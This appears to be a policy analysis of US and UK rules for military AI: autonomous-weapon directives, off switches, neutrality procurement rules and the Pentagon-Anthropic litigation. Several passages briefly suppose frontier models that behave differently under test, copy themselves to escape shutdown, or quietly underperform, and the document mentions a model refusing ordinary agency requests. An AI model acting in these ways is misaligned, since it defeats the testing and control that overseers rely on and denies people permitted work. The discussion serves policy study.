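The Pentagon's most detailed requirements concern weapons. It issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive was meant to reduce the chance that a failure would lead to an unintended attack, and to limit the harm if one occurred. Under the original, according to the Federation of American Scientists, an autonomous weapon system is one that can choose and attack targets after activation "without further intervention by a human operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

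With both types, commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. This does not require a person to approve each shot. American diplomats told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, and that people could exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into an area known to contain only enemy radars may satisfy the requirement, even though the weapon chooses which radar to attack.

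The directive supports this judgement by requiring an interface that operators can readily understand, feedback on what the weapon is doing, and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Anyone who authorises or operates it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

The UK Ministry of Defence similarly insists on "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but accepts that people may exercise it by setting limits in advance. It gives the example of a ship attacked by hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defences may have to fire faster than a person could react.

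An autonomous weapon must pass a senior review twice in the United States, before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field it. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The head of research joins them for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. Some weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
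- weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided that an operator supervises them and they target only objects
- supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles in the same way
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review. Legislators have drafted a provision that would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and explain it, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

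The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons or unarmed systems, so it wouldn't apply to a frontier model that breaks into an enemy's network or one that drafts a battle plan. If a model recommends targets and an officer selects them, the weapon may count as semi-autonomous and so avoid senior review, even if the officer relies heavily on the recommendation.

### From "governable" to an off switch

The Pentagon's "governable" principle calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but that is too general for an engineer to build to. Directive 3000.09 is more specific. A weapon, such as a drone that circles over an area and attacks enemy radars, must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intends. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for further input.

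The engineers can turn this into a design requirement with numbers. The drone might have to stay inside a box ten kilometres wide, attack only within 30 minutes of launch, and abandon an attack within two seconds of a stop command. If it lost contact with its operator for ten seconds, it would disarm itself and fly to a safe point.

Testers can then try to make the drone break these limits. They jam its radio link during an attack, feed it false position data, place a tempting radar just outside the box, and send the stop command at different moments. Suppose that it obeys in all of *n* trials. If its true chance of disobeying were *p*, the chance of such a clean record would be

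(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the drone disobeys 1 per cent of the time, the chance that it obeys in all 300 trials is about 5 per cent. If it does obey in all 300, the testers can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it disobeys less than 1 per cent of the time. To show a rate below one in ten thousand with the same confidence, they would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

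The operator's stop command works best if it acts through a separate circuit that disarms the drone's warhead regardless of what the AI has computed. The operator can then disarm the drone even if its AI has the wrong objective. This makes governability attractive to armed forces that cannot inspect what a network has learned.

The same method is harder to apply to a frontier model. The calculation holds only if the system behaves in war as it did in trials, and a model that can detect a test may not. A model that works through a computer network may have no single circuit to cut, particularly if it can copy itself elsewhere. People also have to notice unintended behaviour before they can stop it, and a slightly slanted intelligence summary is much harder to notice than a drone leaving its assigned area. Finally, switching a system off may be dangerous if a headquarters depends on it. To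 address this last problem, the UK directive asks teams to consider whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational" (keep working in a reduced form).

### The prohibited uses of October 2024

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024, and an accompanying framework prohibited certain uses of AI in national security. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, to unlawfully suppress free speech or access to a lawyer, or to discriminate unlawfully. They also could not use it to infer a person's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone, and could use it to infer emotions only for a lawful and justified reason, such as supporting the health of consenting staff.

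Other prohibitions kept people involved in particular decisions. Agencies could not let AI make the final determination of someone's immigration status. They could use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff, and they had to warn readers when they circulated intelligence analysis based solely on its output. They also could not remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

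The list bound agencies and did not specify values for a model to hold, but it was more precise than the ethical principles. An inspector could check whether a person had made the final decision on an asylum claim, whereas checking compliance with the principles meant first deciding what level of judgement was "appropriate".

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance". The framework was guidance issued under that memorandum, so its prohibitions lapsed too. A fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called the earlier memorandum outdated and said it had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates".

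The new memorandum forbids agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. It does not replace the old rules on emotions, biometrics, casualty estimates, immigration decisions or nuclear weapons. Some of the conduct those rules restricted remains unlawful under the Constitution or other laws. Congress also stated a policy, in the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2025, that AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Trump ordered officials to write a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days. These could restore some of the old limits, but the public would not see any in the annex.

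Observers interpreted the change differently. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the administration was paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw a "more cautious, custodial stance" in the memorandum and an executive order on AI security from the same week. Klare's view fits the orders to develop standard testing methods and baseline security practices. But EPIC is right that something was lost, because a general duty to obey the law does not replace a ban on things the law allows.

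### Which American rules still apply?

The Pentagon's 2020 principles appear to remain in force. Neither Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 nor Trump's June memorandum rescinds them by name, and they predate the Biden memorandum by more than four years, so they can hardly count as guidance "associated" with it. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 also requires AI in weapons to comply with them. But their position is weak, because Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring existing guidance into line with his directives, and Trump has since ordered the Pentagon to update all its relevant policies to match the June memorandum.

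That memorandum uses different terms, calling for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which covers much of what "governable" did but does not mention deactivation. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues chosen objectives. This is among the closest that alignment has come to being an explicit presidential requirement. The definition does not specify who chooses the objectives, but the memorandum repeatedly refers to the chain of command, which suggests that the people in it do.

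The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects a commander from losing a model during an operation. It also means that a developer who discovered a dangerous flaw could not withdraw the model without approval, so the government would have to be able to recognise the flaw and act on it.

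Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, a deadline that fell in early September 2026. It is unclear from the public record whether the Pentagon has done so. Trump's order did not suspend the directive, so the 2023 text applies until a replacement takes effect. The Pentagon must now also review the directive every year.

Gallego (2026), a US senator, questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks to American troops. He asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on their own side, and warned that an adversary might provoke such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that a more basic problem is disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means, and recommends updating the existing definitions. Congress may also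 intervene. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved its own rules.

### Are the principles too general to test?

Much of the language in these documents is open to interpretation. The Pentagon and NATO both call for "appropriate levels" of judgement and care, and Britain wants the relevant people to understand AI systems "appropriately". Two officials could examine the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions without either misreading the text. In 2019 the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt made a related objection to AI ethics in general. He argued that medicine can work from broad principles because doctors have shared aims, professional norms, proven methods of putting principles into practice, and strong legal accountability, all of which AI development lacked.

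Armed forces are better placed than most AI developers on some of these points because they have a long professional tradition, a chain of command and courts martial. But they lack a proven way to test whether a frontier model meets a principle such as "governable".

The UK Ministry of Defence argues that a general rule cannot be more specific. In the cover note to JSP 936, it declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. Two versions of the same weapon could differ in their testing, controls and operator training, and only one might comply. The ministry had already compared AI to electricity in 2022, arguing that planners of a new ship do not begin by asking whether electricity is safe, but deal with the hazards as they design the ship. It said that limits set too early would risk being arbitrary and would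 soon be out of date.

No single numerical threshold could suit every system, because reliability cannot mean the same thing for a payroll tool and a missile. JSP 936 requires each team to set clear performance targets for its own system. But if the real standard exists only inside each project, outsiders cannot tell whether it is strict. The October 2024 list also shows that governments can write some limits precisely and in advance. The ministry accepts that a few concepts might be impossible to deliver ethically, but it thinks this is unlikely and gives no examples.

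JSP 936 also relies on testing. It acknowledges that it may be impossible to explain why a network made a particular decision, and concludes that what matters is how well the system performs. That is reasonable for a system whose faults show up in trials, but a team could meet all its targets without discovering that its system had learned the wrong objective.

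## How does the United States require "truthful" and "neutral" models?

Since July 2025, a presidential order has required US government agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. Most of the Pentagon's older principles concern how staff build and supervise a system, whereas this requirement concerns a model's answers to users. The Pentagon issued contract templates to apply the requirement in October 2026.

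### The two principles

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. In *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), he argued that "ideological biases or social agendas" were distorting AI models, and singled out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). He gave three examples without naming the models. One model had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and Vikings, when users asked for pictures. Another had refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements, but produced them for other races. A third had asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

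The first principle, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. If an analyst asks how many soldiers died in a recent battle and credible estimates conflict, the model should give the range instead of a single number.

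The second principle, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgements in a model's output unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. A model can therefore write a partisan speech on request, but it should not present one party's view as fact when answering a general question about tax.

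The word "intentionally" limits what this rule covers. A developer who trains a model to favour one party has plainly broken it. But a model may pick up a slant that nobody chose, because some views appear more often than others in its training data. The ban on manipulated answers might still cover such a slant, but the order does not make that clear.

### What suppliers must disclose

Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, 120 days to explain how agencies should apply the principles. Its director issued the rules about three weeks late, on 11 December, in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). He repeated both principles but left out the words "such as DEI".

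An agency buying a language model must ask the supplier for at least four things:

- the acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of such matters as training, known risks and test scores
- guides that help staff use the model properly
- a way for users to report answers that breach the principles.

An agency can ask the developer for more information if it thinks the planned use calls for it. It might request the system prompt (the standing instructions that shape a model's answers), the types of output that the developer's filters block, or the methods and results of any tests for bias. It can also ask whether any training took place abroad, and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's regulations, such as China's rules on political content.

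Vought advised agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as a model's numerical parameters, where they could. He also recognised that the importance of each principle depends on how a model is used. For example, truthfulness will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

These disclosures depend heavily on what suppliers choose to report. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that the memorandum lets suppliers evaluate themselves and sets no minimum level of detail for the cards. The card that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, eventually published for its Grok 4 model acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail on how the company was reducing it. The card for Grok 4.1 did not mention bias. Hickok also objects that users' reports go to the supplier, which has a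 conflict of interest. The memorandum partly addresses this by also requiring agencies to set up a process for their own staff to report breaches.

### Contract terms and penalties

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026) contains a full contract clause. It also applies to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, but not yet to the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run facilities such as the national laboratories.

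The clause requires a model to be neutral by default, meaning that its answers must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. The supplier must test for systematic bias, check each year that the model still complies, and give advance notice of changes likely to affect its truthfulness, neutrality or safety. If the department finds material bias, the supplier must correct it at no extra cost.

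A supplier that fails to comply first receives a written notice and time to fix the problem. After that, the department can withhold payment, suspend some of the model's functions, record the failure in the supplier's performance history or terminate the contract. Trump's order also directs agencies to charge the supplier for decommissioning the model if they terminate the contract for non-compliance.

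The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, has taken a less strict approach. Its clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Suppliers must use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The agency dropped a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and capped the decommissioning costs a supplier can owe at 25 per cent of the affected order's value.

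The change came after companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to earlier drafts (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). "Reasonable efforts" is a more realistic standard for a technology that can answer the same question differently each time. But the agency kept the power to run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend a model at any time.

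### The Pentagon and national security systems

The order directed the budget office to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems, a legal category that includes computer systems used for intelligence and military operations. M-26-04 exempts them all but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where feasible. So a chatbot that helps Pentagon staff with routine paperwork would normally have to comply, while a model that helps plan strikes would not.

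Hegseth made no such exception when he banned ideological "tuning" in January 2026. His ban covers classified systems as well as office tools, so it applies to more systems than the White House's neutrality principle, but it prohibits less because it allows tuning that leaves a model able to give "objectively truthful responses".

Hegseth also told the Chief Digital and AI Office to establish "benchmarks for model objectivity" within 90 days, by 9 April 2026, and to make them a primary criterion for buying models. It is unclear from the public record whether the office met the deadline, what the benchmarks measure or what score a model would need. The Department of War did not define objectivity when it released the strategy.

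A commentator quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asked what objectivity would mean "when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities". Testers have no known answers about an enemy's intentions to check a model against, but they could compare its past forecasts with what later happened to see whether it consistently overstated or understated a threat. Targeting priorities are harder to score because they depend partly on what the commander values.

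The Pentagon followed with procurement guidance on 20 October 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that John Tenaglia, who oversees the Pentagon's contracting policy, told acquisition leaders that compliance with the White House's directives was mandatory. He supplied three templates. The first is a form on which the office requesting a model selects how much the supplier must disclose. The second is wording for the invitation to bid, telling suppliers which documents to provide. The third is contract language that makes the requirements part of the work.

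Staff may adapt the templates to the context and risk of each purchase. This flexibility is sensible, since a translation tool and an intelligence assistant raise different problems, but it also means two commands could hold the same model to different standards. The templates deal mainly with documents, so the Pentagon still needs a way to decide whether a model is neutral.

### How testers could measure neutrality

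M-26-04 gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a test for bias. The tester writes two requests that differ only in their political side, such as one for a newspaper column in favour of stricter gun laws and one for a column in favour of looser ones. The tester then compares how long, well argued and heavily qualified the answers are.

A simpler measure is how often the model refuses requests from each side. If it declines 15 per cent from one side and 2 per cent from the other, users on the first side get worse service even if the answers they receive are excellent.

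Testers can also ask people with different political views to rate the answers without telling them which model wrote each one. They should report each group's ratings separately. If left-leaning judges think a model leans right and right-leaning judges think it leans left, the average rating could be perfectly neutral even though neither group considers the model neutral.

These measures can give conflicting results. In a hypothetical example, a tester gives a model 200 pairs of requests for political columns, and judges rate the persuasiveness of each column from 1 to 10. The tester will accept a gap of up to two percentage points in refusal rates and half a point in ratings.

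| Measure | Left-leaning requests | Right-leaning requests | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4 of 200 (2%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 0 | Pass |
| Average rating from left-leaning judges | 7.9 | 6.6 | 1.3 | Fail |
| Average rating from right-leaning judges | 8.1 | 6.0 | 2.1 | Fail |

The model is equally willing to write for both sides but writes more persuasively for the left, and both groups of judges notice. A supplier that reported only the refusal rates could call the model neutral. Even that result is weaker than it looks. If *p* is the refusal rate on each side, *n* is the number of requests per side, and refusals are independent, the standard error of the gap is

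√[2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

With *p* = 0.02 and *n* = 200, this is about 1.4 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a true gap of two points, the most the tester will accept.

Equal treatment can also conflict with the truth. Suppose two parties disagree about whether unemployment rose last year, and reliable figures support one of them. A model that treated both claims as equally credible would look neutral but break the truth-seeking principle. Testers therefore have to separate questions of fact from questions of value before they write their pairs, but people disagree about which category many questions belong in.

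M-26-04 also suggests comparing a model's answers to ambiguous and straightforward questions. A tester might give the model a report that mentions a leak but not who was responsible, then ask which party's staff did it. The truthful answer is that the report does not show this, and a model that repeatedly blames the same party shows a bias. This test is easier to score than a persuasive column because it has a correct answer. The Energy Department's clause calls for both kinds of test where feasible.

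Testers must also decide whether to publish their questions. A June 2026 draft of the General Services Administration's clause would let the government run unannounced tests without disclosing its benchmarks in advance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass the test without changing how it behaves elsewhere, but it also prevents suppliers from knowing what standard they have to meet. Publishing the method and a sample of the questions, while keeping the rest secret, would reduce both problems.

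### Should the government require neutrality?

The case for the policy is that a government serves people of every political view and should not adopt a developer's politics along with its software. Slant can be harder to recognise in a model's summary than in a newspaper, because an official who receives a summary of a long report may not know what it left out. If thousands of officials use the same model, they will all receive the same slant. Trump also limited the order to models the government buys, and said that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market.

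Some of the policy's critics accept much of this. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agreed that the government should evaluate models for bias (Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*). However, the order offers thin evidence. Its three anecdotes do not show how common the problem is. Two of them also concern images, while the order defines the models it covers as ones that generate "natural-language responses".

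The main objection is that the requirement is itself a political choice. The order names DEI as a dogma and offers no example from the right. Its description of DEI includes using concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which academics also study. A developer might reasonably worry that accurately summarizing that research would breach the requirement. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning".

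Defenders of the order can reply that every buyer makes choices about values, and that a rule against favouring any side is fairer than leaving the choice to a handful of companies. M-26-04 supports this argument by dropping the order's reference to DEI. But the order's wording remains in force, so the argument would be stronger if agencies tested for slant in both directions and published the results.

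Critics also say the terms are too vague. McSherry did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and feared that officials could use it to reject suppliers whose content they disliked. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, called the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually", and responded "Hallelujah" when the General Services Administration decided to remove most references to the principles. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the new wording was harder to abuse politically, though an official could still use it to pressure a supplier.

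General wording is defensible, but only if officials apply it consistently. Trump told the budget office to avoid "over-prescription" because developers take different approaches. A detailed list of correct political answers would also be worse than a vague principle. The Pentagon's adoption of Grok has already raised doubts about consistency. On the day the department released Hegseth's ban on ideological tuning, he announced that its networks would carry Grok, Defense One reported.

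A coalition that included Hickok's organisation complained to the budget office that Grok was neither objective nor neutral. It cited output about a "white genocide" in South Africa and apparent scepticism about the Holocaust's death toll. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". By March 2026, according to Hickok, the administration had taken no action against Grok and was expanding its use. Agencies had little obligation to act quickly, because M-26-04 requires them to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". The coalition's examples, like the order's, are anecdotes. Showing whether Grok is less neutral than its competitors would require applying the same test to every supplier's model.

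## Who decides what a military AI model will refuse to do?

The Pentagon and Anthropic have fought over whether a developer may rule out some military uses of its model altogether. This is a separate issue from the neutrality rules, which govern how a model answers. The dispute began with one contract clause and led to two court rulings within a month, one for each side.

### Training, monitoring and contract

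A developer can limit how a model is used through its training, monitoring software or the contract. Suppose an intelligence analyst asks a model to search millions of phone records for people with a suspicious calling pattern. If the limit is in the training, the model declines. If it is in monitoring software, a separate program detects the request and may block it. If it is only in the contract, the model runs the search, the agency breaches the contract, and the developer may never find out.

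The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out which of these limits applied to Claude Gov, the version of Claude that the Pentagon had used since March 2025.

| Where the limit sits | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | General training to follow human values and intentions | A version tailored to national security work |
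| Monitoring software | Detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Contract | Full usage policy | A shorter policy that bars lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |

The tailoring affected what government users could do with Claude. In 2025 the commercial model refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. By contrast, Anthropic fine-tuned a Claude model for classified work, according to sworn testimony reported in *Anthropic vs DoW 6*. The Pentagon's usage policy was also more permissive than the commercial one, allowing analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

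The two limits in dispute were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. The parties were therefore arguing about what the Pentagon would promise, though they later argued about what Anthropic might build into future models.

### What the "any lawful use" clause does

In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" clause added to the Pentagon's AI contracts by 8 July. The order appears under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

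The clause leaves the law as the only limit, and the law can change without any change to the contract. If Congress permits a new kind of surveillance, the supplier has already agreed to it. Some of the existing restraint on autonomous weapons comes from Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that the department can rewrite.

A model's training can still make it refuse a task that the clause permits, so a buyer that wants fewer refusals needs other contract terms or a different model.

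### How the negotiations failed

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a wider deployment of Claude, on the GenAI.mil platform. Until then the relationship had gone well. The Pentagon's security agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the company had won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's contractual limits were in place throughout.

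For the new deployment, Pentagon officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and argued that AI makes new kinds of domestic surveillance possible, which lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote the current laws.

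The Pentagon could answer a claim about reliability with test results, but no test of Claude's accuracy could show that surveillance laws are adequate, because that depends on what a government should be allowed to do.

Michael objected to giving a supplier any say over operations. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's limits, which a commander under attack would hardly have time to do.

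He also cited an Anthropic executive who questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked the episode to Palantir, a defence software company, and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that it "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. The government does not dispute that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it took any action, that he had no objection to that use of Claude.

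A Pentagon spokesman said that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operate without human involvement, both uses that Anthropic had forbidden, WFMD reported. If that is true, the two sides disagreed less over how to use Claude than over who had the right to decide.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government has not disputed, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a legal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, which lets the government exclude it. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production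 Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions, which would treat Claude as a necessity rather than a danger.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that some uses were "simply outside the bounds" of what the technology could safely and reliably do. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the armed forces "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

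He formalised the exclusion on 3 March under two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress enacted after a 2010 review of threats to military networks, lets the defence secretary keep a risky supplier out of national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives a similar power but defines the risk more broadly. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. The same day, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

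Anthropic went to court on 9 March. It needed two cases because Congress had assigned all challenges under the 2018 Act to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin heard the challenge under Section 3252. She temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and gave her final judgment on 27 August. *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* reproduces the March order.

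She found no evidence that Anthropic was likely to sabotage its model. Michael had set out the government's entire rationale in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that Claude might "drift" as the company introduced new data. The evidence before the court contradicted him. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic must train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon then test before anyone approves it for operational use.

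By the end of the case, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its lawyers argued at one hearing that such models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot vet them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). This concern is serious, and much of the research on misalignment supports it, but it applies to every supplier of frontier models and so gives no reason to single out one.

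The government's remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, which the First Amendment forbids. She said their conduct did not fit a real fear of sabotage, because Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security, Michael had kept negotiating after the designation, and the government had later discussed using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work.

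Lin also held that the designation violated Section 3252. That law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of an adversary. The law also requires the defence secretary to conclude that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed which alternatives Hegseth had considered. Lin found that his ban on all commercial dealings between Anthropic and defence contractors exceeded the powers the statute grants, and that the government should have let the company respond before acting. She rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and stressed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

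### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026) had already declined on 8 April to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion two to one in case No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

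The outcome depended on how the 2018 Act defines a supply chain risk. The definition includes the risk that any person may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product in order to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind, but the majority read the words more literally. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, neither of which requires a bad motive. The judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic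 does it".

Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote kill switch, so it could not manipulate a model that the Pentagon already held. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". An old model might be safe from interference, but the armed forces will need newer ones, which Anthropic will have trained.

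The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" with Anthropic instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude. It treated any failure to give advance notice as harmless because Anthropic had since seen the Pentagon's reasons, contested them and lost.

The two courts disagree less about the statutes than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252. The courts do disagree about why the Pentagon acted.

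| Question | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Which law applied? | Section 3252 | The 2018 Act |
| Who can pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| When was notice due? | Before the exclusion | Afterwards was acceptable |

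Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument on motive, which rests on the order of events. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a large contract even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and it acted only when he refused the clause.

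That sequence is good evidence that the refusal triggered the exclusion. Criticism may still have played a part, because Michael's own memorandum lists Anthropic's behaviour in the press among the things that raised the risk. Lin's finding is also easier to support for the measures she reviewed, which included a ban on unrelated business with defence contractors. A dispute over one contract term does not explain a measure that broad. It could more plausibly explain the exclusion before the D.C. Circuit, which concerned the use of Claude in the Pentagon's own systems and in its contractors' work on them.

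### What the training argument means for other developers

Every developer of a frontier model trains new versions and shapes their behaviour in training. On the majority's reading, a developer that teaches its next model to decline a type of request is designing the product to deny a function. If a developer trains a model to refuse all questions about making nerve agents, and a military laboratory needs help with nerve agents to build a detector, the developer has probably met the definition, even if it had a sensible reason and announced the rule openly.

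A supplier that meets the definition is excluded only if the defence secretary decides to act, and he has little reason to exclude one that will fix the problem. In practice, the secretary's willingness to tolerate developers' limits protects most of them. Anthropic had shown in its contract which uses it objected to, and its control over training meant it could act on those objections later. A company that trains its models the same way but signs the clause is unlikely to face the same treatment.

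The majority's concern is more convincing if the Pentagon cannot tell what a new version will do, but testing can usually detect open refusals. If a new model refused 5 per cent of requests of some kind, there is only about a 0.6 per cent chance (0.95<sup>100</sup>) that 100 independent test requests of that kind would produce no refusal. Testers could reject the new version and keep the old one while they looked for another supplier. It is much harder to detect a restriction that appears only in conditions the testers did not reproduce, or a model that quietly does worse work instead of refusing. Hegseth's wish to field new models within 30 days of public release also leaves less time for testing.

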